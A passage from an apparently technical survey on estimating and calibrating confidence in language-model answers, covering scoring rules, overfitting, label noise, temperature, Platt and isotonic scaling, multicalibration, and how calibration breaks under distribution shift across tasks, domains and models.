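A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller. The slope of one answer's log loss with respect to its log-odds is $c - y$, so each training step changes weight $j$ in proportion to $(y - c)\,x_j$. Suppose the estimator gives "Canberra" a confidence of 0.88, the yes-probability is 0.91 and the step size is 0.1. Because the answer is right, the weight on the yes-probability rises by 0.1 × 0.12 × 0.91 = 0.011. If the answer had been wrong, the weight would have fallen by 0.080.

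Without a penalty, training a logistic regression ends when these changes cancel out over the whole training set. For the constant $w_0$, this means that the confidences and the labels have the same sum, so the average confidence equals the base rate, at least on the training answers.

Developers usually standardise each feature first by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Without this step, the network would need very large weights to use the tiny differences in saturated features, and the weight penalty would prevent such weights.

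### Why log loss and squared error reward true probabilities

Take all the answers with the same feature vector, and suppose that a share $p$ of them are right. If the estimator gives them confidence $c$, their expected log loss is $-p\ln c-(1-p)\ln(1-c)$. Its slope is

$$-\frac{p}{c} + \frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

which is zero only at $c = p$. With $p = 0.8$, the loss is 0.500 at a confidence of 0.8, 0.545 at 0.9 and 0.693 at 0.5. Expected squared error is also lowest at $p$, as in the earlier example with a chance of 0.7. Not every plausible loss works this way. The expected absolute error $|c - y|$ is 0.32 at a confidence of 0.8 but only 0.20 at a confidence of 1, so an estimator trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

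Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, state that the function with the lowest expected log loss returns, for every feature vector, the true probability that an answer with those features is correct. This result assumes that the function can take any shape and that it is trained on the whole population of answers. A real estimator has a restricted shape and is trained on a few hundred or a few thousand labels, so it can be miscalibrated even on data like its training data.

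### Too few labels and too many choices

When there are more features than labelled answers, a linear model can almost always separate the right training answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the features are noise. Doubling all the weights then lowers the log loss, so without a penalty on large weights they grow indefinitely, and every training answer gets a confidence near 0 or 1. The model also gives new answers extreme confidences, many of which are wrong.

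*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a sound way to limit this overfitting. The procedure compresses the features into a smaller number of components and fits a penalised logistic regression to them. It chooses the number of components and the strength of the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. All answers to one question stay in the same fold, because otherwise the estimator could do well on the held-out fifth by recognising questions it had seen in training.

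The rule for ending training can also harm calibration. Srey and colleagues stopped when AUROC on validation answers had not improved for 20 passes through the data, but AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers, not on their values. With a single feature, the ranking stops changing once the weight has the right sign, while the constant $w_0$ may still be far from its best value. With about 800 training answers, batches of 32 and a step size of 0.001, the constant can move by roughly 0.5 in 20 passes, whereas a base rate of 75% corresponds to log-odds of 1.1. This may be why their single-feature estimators had an average ECE of around 0.3 on familiar datasets, which is very poor for a model with only a slope and a constant to learn.

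A developer can also overfit by hand, by choosing prompts on the test data. Suppose 20 sets of follow-up questions all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the developer compares them on 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.037. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.77 on average, and the extra 0.07 will disappear on new answers. The developer can avoid this by choosing prompts on validation answers and using the test answers only once.

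### Wrong correctness labels

More data does not remove systematic errors in the labels. Suppose the labelling method marks a share $a$ of right answers as wrong and a share $b$ of wrong answers as right. An answer with a true chance $p$ of being right then gets a positive label with probability

$$p' = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

and the estimator learns $p'$. If exact matching rejects 30% of right answers because of their wording and accepts no wrong ones, a true chance of 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.63. Test labels from the same method would make the estimator look perfectly calibrated. The ranking survives if the error rates are the same for all answers. If exact matching mostly rejects long answers, the estimator learns to distrust length.

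Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 of Qwen-3-8B's answers from each of three datasets. On SciQ, which contains science questions, labels based on word overlap (ROUGE-1) agreed with the person on only 56% of answers, while labels from a Gemini model acting as judge agreed on 94%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, ROUGE-1 agreed on 95% and Gemini on 97%, so a labelling method that works on one dataset can be unreliable on another. Estimators trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC, but they had an advantage because the judge also labelled the test answers.

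### Equal weights for right and wrong answers

When most answers are right, developers often balance the classes to give the wrong answers more influence, as Sam and colleagues did with QueRE. If a fraction $b$ of the answers are right, each right answer gets weight $\frac{1}{2b}$ and each wrong one gets $\frac{1}{2(1-b)}$. For $b = 0.8$, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5.

Consider 100 answers with the same features and a true chance of 0.8. The 80 right answers have a total weight of 80 × 0.625 = 50, and the 20 wrong ones have 20 × 2.5 = 50. The two classes pull equally hard, so the weighted log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.5. In general, the reported odds are

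$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-b}{b}$$

| True chance of being right | Reported confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

A program that accepts only answers scored above 0.8 would reject those with a true 0.9 chance of being right. Randomly removing right answers until they equal the wrong ones in number has the same effect.

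A developer who knows about the weighting can easily correct for it by adding $\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$ to the log-odds. Here that term is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, which turns 0.5 back into 0.8. Leaving out the class weights avoids the error, and a developer who wants to catch more wrong answers can raise the threshold instead.

### Output probabilities and internal activations

Good training cannot recover information that the features lack. Liu and colleagues argue that a language model's output probabilities leave out useful information about correctness. If a classifier is trained perfectly with log loss on the label of interest, its output contains everything its input reveals about that label. A language model is instead trained to predict text. Liu and colleagues prove that when the training loss rewards something other than the true probability of the label, the input can contain information about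 the label that the output lacks. The proof shows only that such cases exist, so experiments are needed to measure how much a real model's outputs leave out.

They tested this on three models from 2023 and 2024, using random forests to predict correctness. For free-form answers, the forest received 20 features based on token probabilities, 10 from the question and 10 from the answer. These features included the highest, lowest and average values of the entropy and the logprobs. A second forest also received activations from the middle layer. For the Llama models, this gave 8,212 features, and a selection step kept the 20 probability features and 300 activations. In a third version, a different language model read the question and answer and supplied all the features. The table gives AUROC.

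| Questions | Target model | Best single score | Probability features | With own activations | From another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| | LLaMA3-8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| MMLU | Gemma-7B | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.765 |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| | LLaMA3-8B | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.766 |

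Across these and two further tasks, translation and reading comprehension, activations improved on the probability features in all 12 comparisons, by 0.044 on average. Combining the probability features gained only 0.017 over the best single score, although picking that score after the fact favored it. Gemma-7B's features predicted LLaMA2-7B's errors on TriviaQA better than LLaMA2-7B's own features did. Some of the useful information is therefore probably about the right answer, which a second model can encode even when the target model doesn't.

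Liu and colleagues also conclude that better discrimination led to better calibration, but their evidence for this is weaker. After correction, activations gave a lower ECE than probability features in six of nine cases, but on TriviaQA every forest had a worse Brier score than plain average entropy. One forest's ECE of 0.043 is also hard to reconcile with its Brier score of 0.334, because a forest with an ECE that low should have a Brier score below about 0.3 even if it cannot rank answers at all.

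Srey and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026, with 19 kinds of features, five newer models and seven datasets. They tested each linear estimator on the dataset it had been trained on.

| Features | Numbers per answer | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | thousands | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Spread of activations across layers, plus entropy | 3 | 0.756 | 0.154 |
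| Ten highest token probabilities, averaged over positions | 10 | 0.753 | 0.185 |
| Highest token probability, averaged over positions | 1 | 0.572 | 0.282 |

Using ten output probabilities instead of one raised AUROC by 0.18, and replacing the ten with activations raised it by only another 0.075. So the output distribution held much more information than its single highest probability. Activations gave the best ranking but were less well calibrated than the two short vectors, as expected when thousands of weights are fitted to 800 answers. About 128 to 256 labels were enough for a useful AUROC.

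A hidden layer helped mainly when the features were weak. It helped little with activations, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that two-layer networks performed no differently from linear models. The average gain from QueRE's deeper network was similarly small, at 0.003.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Post-hoc calibration fits a simple function to the estimator's scores without changing the estimator or its features. It needs labelled answers that the estimator was not trained on, because confidences on the training answers look more accurate than they would on new answers.

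Temperature scaling divides the target model's token scores by one fitted number $t$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and corrects overconfidence. If one token scores 12 higher than each of 1,000 rivals, its probability is 0.994 at $t = 1$ and 0.29 at $t = 2$. For a single confidence, the same method divides the log-odds by $t$. At $t = 2$ this turns 0.994 into 0.93, and no temperature can bring it below 0.5, which is still too high on a task where the target model is usually wrong.

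Platt scaling adds a shift. If $s$ is the score, usually expressed as log-odds, the corrected confidence is

$$f(s) = \sigma(a s + b)$$

The slope $a$ corrects confidences that are too far from 0.5 or too close to it, and $b$ raises or lowers them all. For Llama-3.1-8B's P(True) scores on GSMHard, Ma and colleagues fitted $a = 0.57$ and $b = -1.74$. Applied to log-odds, these values change a confidence of 0.9 to 0.38 and one of 0.99 to 0.71.

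Isotonic regression assumes only that confidence should not fall as the score rises. Among all non-decreasing functions, it chooses the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled answers:

$$\min_{f \text{ non-decreasing}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(f(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

Isotonic regression sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher accuracy. On the ten answers A to J from the earlier table, it gives J a confidence of 0, H and I 0.5, C to G 0.8, and A and B 1. The Brier score on these answers falls from 0.186 to 0.13. Isotonic regression can fit curves that a slope and a shift cannot, but with few labels it also fits chance patterns in the data. Here, the confidence of 1 is based on only two correct answers.

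### What calibration achieved on mathematics problems

Ma and colleagues tested these methods on the saturated scores discussed earlier. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, they fitted each function on 919 answers and tested it on 400 others. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the mean answer-token probability from 0.622 to 0.064, with a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.110. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.091. The other raw scores improved as well:

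| Score | Raw ECE | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, mean | 0.622 | 0.064 |
| Answer, geometric mean | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Response, mean | 0.457 | 0.055 |
| Response, geometric mean | 0.320 | 0.060 |
| P(True) | 0.333 | 0.057 |
| Dropout | 0.152 | 0.122 |

Dropout had the lowest ECE before correction and the highest after it. A developer with labelled answers can make this correction, so they have little reason to choose a score for its calibration beforehand.

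For the mean answer-token probability, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. For P(True) scores, it was compared with Platt scaling and had a lower ECE in only six combinations, a higher ECE in eight and the same ECE in one. Platt scaling also fits a shift, which may correct most of the error that temperature scaling leaves, so a more flexible curve would have little to add. Correction can also worsen a score that is already well calibrated. Isotonic regression raised the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's P(True) on GSM8K from 0.055 to 0.076.

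Fifty labelled answers were enough for large improvements on all three problem sets. GSMHard needed the fewest labels because it takes errors to reveal overconfidence, and Llama-3.1-8B gets only 35% of GSMHard problems right. A random sample of 50 answers contains about 32 errors on GSMHard, compared with about nine on GSM8K.

### Why a monotone map adds no ranking power

Temperature scaling of the answer probabilities on GSMHard also cut the Brier score from 0.606 to 0.219, only slightly better than the 0.228 from always predicting the base rate. The scaled confidences are well calibrated, but they barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

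Platt scaling with a positive slope is a strictly increasing function of the score, so it keeps every pair of answers in the same order and does not change AUROC. Isotonic regression can create ties, which move AUROC slightly up or down, but it never places an answer above one that originally scored higher.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, express the limit as a decomposition. If $f$ is the fitted function, the expected squared error of $f(s)$ is

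$$N + I + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(s) - q(s))^2\bigr]$$

Here $q(s)$ is the true accuracy at score $s$, and $N$ is the randomness that would remain even with all the available features. $I$ measures how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same score. Recalibration can reduce only the last term of the equation. In their example, every answer has a confidence of 0.9, 80% are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16 and brings ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 is entirely $I$, since a feature that detected questions about time conversion could predict every error.

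### Calibration within groups

The same problem can affect answers that are not all right or all wrong. Suppose an estimator gives 200 answers a confidence of 0.75.

| Group | Answers | Confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 100 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 too low |
| Chemistry | 100 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 too high |
| Together | 200 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

ECE over all 200 answers is 0, yet a program with a threshold of 0.7 would accept chemistry answers that are wrong 45% of the time. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) makes the same point with an estimator that can be overconfident about every academic citation and underconfident about every state capital, but perfectly calibrated on average.

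Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found that confidence can match accuracy on average but not within groups of answers. Among Qwen3-8B's answers to computer security questions with confidences between 0.7 and 0.8, the mean confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% for the roughly 34 answers where the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, and 91% for the other 53. The sample is small, but a gap of about 40 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

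Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection $G$:

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = v,\; x \in g) = v \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every confidence } v$$

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) credits the idea to 2018 work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. If the groups do not overlap, a developer can calibrate each one separately. Overlapping groups are harder to calibrate. A question about drug law, for example, belongs to both medicine and law, and correcting the calibration of one group can worsen that of the other.

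Fedorova and colleagues' method repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the combination's share of all answers. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy and stops when every group's error is small enough. In the history and chemistry example, two corrections lower the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.1475. They also raise AUROC from 0.5 to 0.77 because they use the subject as additional information.

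A logistic regression achieves part of multicalibration if its inputs include a 0-or-1 feature for each group. Training without a penalty makes the average confidence in each group equal to the fraction of that group's training answers that are correct. But the regression can still be overconfident at high confidences and underconfident at low ones within a group, which multicalibration rules out.

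Fedorova and colleagues compared groups based on the question's topic with groups based on the written reasoning, such as whether it expresses doubt or revises an earlier claim. Another language model assigned the reasoning groups. The table gives Brier scores on held-out answers from Qwen3-8B.

| Calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
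| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Calibrating all answers together brought the largest improvement on every dataset. On every dataset except PopQA, reasoning groups then helped more than topic groups, and adding topic groups to them made little further difference. Topic groups may still be worth including where errors do serious harm, as in medicine, because a low average Brier score does not guarantee good calibration on medical questions. Each additional group needs labeled answers. Twenty groups with ten confidence levels make 200 combinations, and an accuracy estimated from ten answers can have a standard error of 0.16, almost as large as the gaps in the history and chemistry example.

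## Why the estimator's confidence fails on other tasks, domains and models

Calibration by group matters most when the mix of groups changes. In the history and chemistry example, an estimator gave every answer a confidence of 0.75, which was right on average because half of the answers were about history. If 90% of the questions were about chemistry, the same target model would get 59% right, and the same estimator's confidence of 0.75 would be 0.16 too high.

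### Three kinds of shift

An estimator learns from pairs of a feature vector $x$ and a correctness label $y$. The probability of such a pair can be split in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift is a change in how often each feature value occurs, $P(x)$, while the chance of being right at each value, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, new users might ask about more obscure subjects, so that the target model gives its answers low probabilities more often, although answers with a given probability are still wrong equally often. An estimator that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ perfectly would remain calibrated, but a real one learns it well only for feature values that were common in training and can be far off elsewhere.

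Label shift is a change in the base rate of right answers, $P(y)$, while the distribution of the features among right answers and among wrong answers, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. A harder test has more wrong answers, but under pure label shift their features have the same distribution as those of the wrong answers on the easier test.

Concept shift is a change in how a feature value relates to correctness, beyond what a new base rate explains. For example, a low minimum token probability in a one-word answer usually means that the target model was unsure of the answer. In a long answer, it may only mean that the model was unsure whether to write "is" or "was".

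| Shift | Effect on the confidence of a perfectly fitted estimator | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | None | Can rise or fall |
| Label | Off by the same amount in log-odds for every answer | None |
| Concept | Off by amounts that vary with the features | Can fall, even below 0.5 |

The kind of shift depends on what the feature vector contains. If it includes the question's subject, a move towards chemistry questions is a covariate shift, and a good estimator lowers its average confidence without adjustment. If the vector leaves out the subject, as in the example above, the same move is a label shift and the estimator keeps returning 0.75.

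### The effect of a lower base rate

Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the error under label shift. For a base rate $b$, the odds that an answer with features $x$ is right are

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}$$

Label shift leaves the first factor on the right alone and changes only the second. If an estimator trained at base rate $b$ returns the confidence $c$, the correct confidence $c'$ at a new base rate $b'$ therefore satisfies

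$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose 70% of the training answers were right and the estimator returns 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. The training base rate contributed odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the features contributed a factor of 9/2.33 = 3.86. On a new task where 35% of answers are right, the base rate contributes odds of only 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. The correct odds are therefore 3.86 × 0.54 = 2.08, and the correct confidence is 0.675.

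The correction multiplies all odds by the same number, here 0.23, but its effect on the confidence depends on where the confidence started.

| Confidence returned | Correct confidence at a base rate of 35% |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.675 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

In a small invented example, the estimator returns only 0.9 or 0.3 and is perfectly calibrated on its training task.

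| Confidence | Training task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 of 200 right (90%) | 54 of 80 right (67.5%) |
| 0.3 | 30 of 100 right (30%) | 9 of 100 right (9%) |
| All answers | 210 of 300 right (70%) | 63 of 180 right (35%) |

On both tasks, six sevenths of the right answers and two ninths of the wrong ones get a confidence of 0.9. AUROC depends only on these two fractions, so it is 0.82 on both. ECE, however, rises from 0 on the first task to 0.22 on the new one. If a program accepted answers with confidence above 0.8, 32.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong on the new task, compared with 10% on the first. A good AUROC on a new task is therefore no evidence that the confidences there are calibrated.

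The error also occurs in the other direction. An estimator trained at a base rate of 35% and used on a task where it is 70% returns 0.675 when 0.90 would be correct, so the program sends many good answers to a checker unnecessarily. The earlier correction for balanced classes, which QueRE's regression needs, is this formula with $b = 0.5$.

Real tasks rarely differ by label shift alone, because harder questions tend to change how the target model answers as well as how often it is right. AUROC gives a partial test for this. If it falls when the estimator is applied to a new task, domain or model, more than the base rate has changed.

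### Moving a calibration function between problem sets and models

Ma and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and isotonic regression to the mean answer-token probability in one setting and applied the result unchanged in another. The settings differed in the target model (Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B-Instruct) or the set of mathematics problems (GSM8K or GSMHard). Llama answers 82.4% of the GSM8K problems and 35.0% of the GSMHard problems correctly, and Qwen answers 93.8% and 70.1%. The table gives ECE in the new setting.

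| Fitted on | Applied to | Uncorrected | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
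| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

For Llama, a function fitted on the easy problems (GSM8K) lowered ECE on the hard ones (GSMHard), while a function fitted on the hard problems raised ECE on the easy ones by about 0.2. Ma and colleagues describe this transfer as asymmetric. Most of the asymmetry arises because Llama's raw scores average close to 1 on both sets, which is 0.17 too high on GSM8K and 0.62 too high on GSMHard. Almost any function that lowers the scores will therefore help on GSMHard, but the isotonic function fitted on GSM8K still left an ECE of 0.413 there, compared with 0.064 for a function fitted on GSMHard itself.

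Base rates account for most of the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy in both directions. If the borrowed isotonic function was too low throughout on GSM8K, its average confidence there was 0.824 − 0.355 = 0.47. The label-shift formula turns this into about 0.88, which is 0.06 above Llama's accuracy. In the opposite direction, the average confidence was 0.76, and the formula gives 0.27, which is 0.08 below the accuracy of 0.35. This check is rough because it applies the formula to an average instead of to each answer.

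When Ma and colleagues applied the temperature fitted to Qwen on GSM8K to Llama, the ECE was 0.824, which the base rate cannot explain. This ECE equals Llama's accuracy, as it would if every confidence were close to zero. Qwen's token probabilities are so saturated that calibration on GSM8K required a temperature of 3.90, compared with 1.82 for Llama. A temperature of 3.90 is far too high for less extreme scores. In the earlier example of a token with 1,000 rivals, it would lower the token's probability from 0.994 to 0.02.

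The same failure lowered ECE on GSMHard. Applying Qwen's temperature of 4.48 to Llama cut its ECE from 0.622 to 0.304, but only because confidences near zero are less wrong when 65% of the answers are wrong. The Brier score was 0.306, worse than the 0.228 from always predicting the base rate. A lower ECE after transfer can therefore come from two errors that partly cancel.

The two isotonic functions fitted on GSMHard carried over fairly well between the models, giving an ECE of 0.095 for Llama and 0.113 for Qwen, even though the models' accuracies on that dataset differ by 35 percentage points. A developer could not have predicted from the raw scores that these two transfers would work and that the transfer from Qwen to Llama on GSM8K would fail.

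### Predicting whether a new coding agent will succeed

The label-shift formula can be tested on real data by correcting each confidence with the true base rate of the new setting and measuring the remaining error. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) did this for coding agents, which are language models that work on a programming task step by step. The predictor uses two sets of boosted trees, one to estimate the chance that a run will succeed and the other to estimate the chance that it will fail. A program stops the run as soon as either confidence reaches 0.95. The features describe the agent's actions and the feedback it receives, so the audit is evidence about shift in general rather than token probabilities specifically.

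Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 software-repair tasks, and left each agent out of training in turn to serve as the new target. At the moment of stopping, predictions of success averaged 0.966 confidence and were overconfident by only 0.019, while predictions of failure averaged 0.961 and were overconfident by 0.106. Correcting for each agent's base rate reduced these gaps to 0.017 and 0.042.

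Nearly all of the second improvement comes from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro. All of its runs in the data succeeded, but 25 of them were predicted to fail, with an average confidence of 0.958. These 25 errors contribute 0.067 to the overall gap of 0.106. Without them, the gap before any correction is about 0.042. The correction therefore barely changed the average error in predictions of failure for the other nine agents.

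One reason is that the formula has little effect on confidences near 1. If the base rate falls from 70% to 60%, a confidence of 0.96 should fall only to 0.94. Another possible reason is the stopping rule, which records a confidence when it first reaches 0.95. This selects moments when the confidence is too high by chance, and adjusting for the base rate does not remove that bias. Base rates did matter across agents, however, with predictions of success less overconfident for agents that succeeded more often (rank correlation −0.79).

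Three large errors remained after the correction. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were overconfident by 0.142, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were overconfident by 0.111 and 0.105. To check whether such differences were common, Cao trained 45 predictors, each leaving out a different pair of agents, and compared the corrected errors for the two agents in each pair. The median difference was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure, both below the 0.05 threshold Cao had set in advance as evidence of broad differences between agents. The errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted whichever other agent was left out.

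A developer could therefore test the predictor on a few new agents, find it adequate, and still be badly wrong about the next one. How far this applies elsewhere is uncertain, because the two errors did not clearly recur on a second benchmark. On that benchmark, the predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini.

### When the ranking fails too

A confidence score can become miscalibrated on unfamiliar text and also stop ranking answers correctly. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested them on filings, financial news and general tweets. One was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, which wrote its findings as a list in JSON, a data format that adds brackets and labels. The other was BERT, an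 older network that labels each word instead of writing text.

For Qwen, Zheng and colleagues compared the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole output with the same mean over only the tokens of each name. For BERT, they averaged the probabilities of the chosen labels. The prediction target was whether the extracted name was right.

| Confidence score | AUROC: filings | News | Tweets | ECE: filings | News | Tweets |
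|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| Qwen, name tokens only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.370 |
| BERT, label probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.074 |

Label shift alone would have left every AUROC unchanged, so the features, their meaning, or both must have changed. Qwen's whole-output score gave a better ranking than its other score on filings but a worse one on news and tweets, so a developer who chose between them using filings would have picked the score that did worse on the other two.

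A model can stay calibrated in a new domain even as its confidence becomes much worse at separating correct outputs from wrong ones. Between filings and news, BERT's AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.633, while its ECE fell slightly, from 0.102 to 0.071. BERT was right about 66.7% of the names it extracted from filings and 39.1% of those from news. Since average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, BERT's average confidence must have been at least 0.56 on filings and at most 0.46 on news. Its confidence therefore fell roughly in line with its accuracy. AUROC and ECE both have to be measured again in a new setting, since neither predicts the other.

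Zheng and colleagues suggest that the JSON format weakened the whole-output score. Once Qwen has learned the format, it gives brackets and labels probabilities near 1 on any text. These tokens make up most of the output and dilute the effect of the low-probability tokens, as the 20 extra tokens did in the earlier 25-token answer. The whole-output score averaged above 0.9 even for wrong extractions from tweets.

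Dilution harms the ranking when outputs differ in length, because a doubtful name lowers the score of a long output less than that of a short one. If all format tokens have probability 0.999, a 60-token output containing a four-token name with probability 0.5 per token scores about 0.95, while a 20-token output containing a four-token name with probability 0.7 per token scores about 0.93, so the more doubtful name ranks higher. But the same format tokens were present on filings, where the whole-output score was the best of Qwen's scores, so dilution can be only part of the explanation. Filings use standard phrases, and an unusual sentence in a filing may be hard to process and also lower the probability of the whole output. This link between difficulty and probability might not hold in news and tweets.

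Confidence was better calibrated when Zheng and colleagues sampled five more outputs and used the share that contained the same name. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.12 on all three kinds of text. On news and tweets, however, the names with the most votes were less accurate than those with somewhat fewer. The overall ECE was low despite these errors, which occurred at the confidences where a program would accept an extraction without checking it.

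The loss depends on how much the target model gets right. On filings, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but this fell below 2% when the system answered only the 40% of sentences with the highest name confidence. On news, 58.8% of all sentences contained an error, compared with between 15% and 25% of the most confident ones. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores could be used to select a useful subset of correct ones. The three collections also differ in topic, date and annotation rules, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing style.

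### Follow-up questions on new datasets and models

Sam and colleagues tested whether a regression on QueRE's follow-up questions would work in settings it was not trained on. For LLaMA3-70B, they trained it on SQuAD and tested it on Natural Questions, and vice versa. They also trained it on one size of LLaMA3 and tested it on another, using SQuAD. The table compares its AUROC with that of a regression trained in the test setting and that of the model's probability of answering yes to "Do you think your answer is correct?"

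| Trained on | Tested on | One yes-probability | QueRE, transferred | QueRE, trained in the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | 0.798 | 0.896 | 0.953 |
| Natural Questions | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.793 | 0.894 |
| 3B model | 8B model | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.949 |
| 8B model | 70B model | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.894 |

QueRE still ranked answers fairly well after transfer, with AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, but its advantage over the single yes-probability shrank considerably. That advantage measures the benefit of the other features. The yes-probability alone loses nothing in transfer, since a regression with one feature can only keep or reverse the order of the answers. QueRE kept 64% of its advantage from SQuAD to Natural Questions, 42% from the 8B to the 70B model, 31% from the 3B to the 8B model and only 10% from Natural Questions to SQuAD, where about 50 extra features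 added 0.011 to the AUROC.

Linear models trained on LLaMA3-70B's activations did much worse. On each of the two datasets, the model trained on that dataset had an AUROC of 0.71. When each model was tested on the other dataset, the AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.50, about the same as guessing. The patterns each model had learned evidently worked only on the dataset it was trained on.

Sam and colleagues reported only AUROC for the transferred regressions, and their ECE results cover only data like the regressions' training data. It is therefore unknown whether QueRE's confidences are calibrated after transfer, and the worked example of label shift gives reason to doubt that they are. The transfers also involved only small changes, since both datasets ask for short factual answers and all the models came from one family. If exact matching marked answers in the same formats wrong on both datasets,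 a regression that had learned to detect those formats would also appear to transfer.

An earlier test involved more varied models. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024), Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained logistic regressions on features that required no token probabilities. They asked each question again after paraphrasing the prompt, shuffling or repeating some of its sentences, or removing common words such as "the". The features measured how much the answers varied in wording and meaning. They then applied a regression trained on one model's answers to another model's answers on the same dataset.

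Four target models, including Llama-2-13B and GPT-4, and four question-answering datasets give 48 cases in which a regression trained on one model's answers is applied to another's. Compared with a regression trained on the target model itself, the average loss in AUROC was only about 0.02. The largest loss was 0.08, when a regression trained on Llama's answers to questions about a conversation was applied to Flan-UL2's answers. On trivia questions, a regression trained on Mistral-7B's answers reached an AUROC of 0.95 on GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.96 for one trained on GPT-4's answers.

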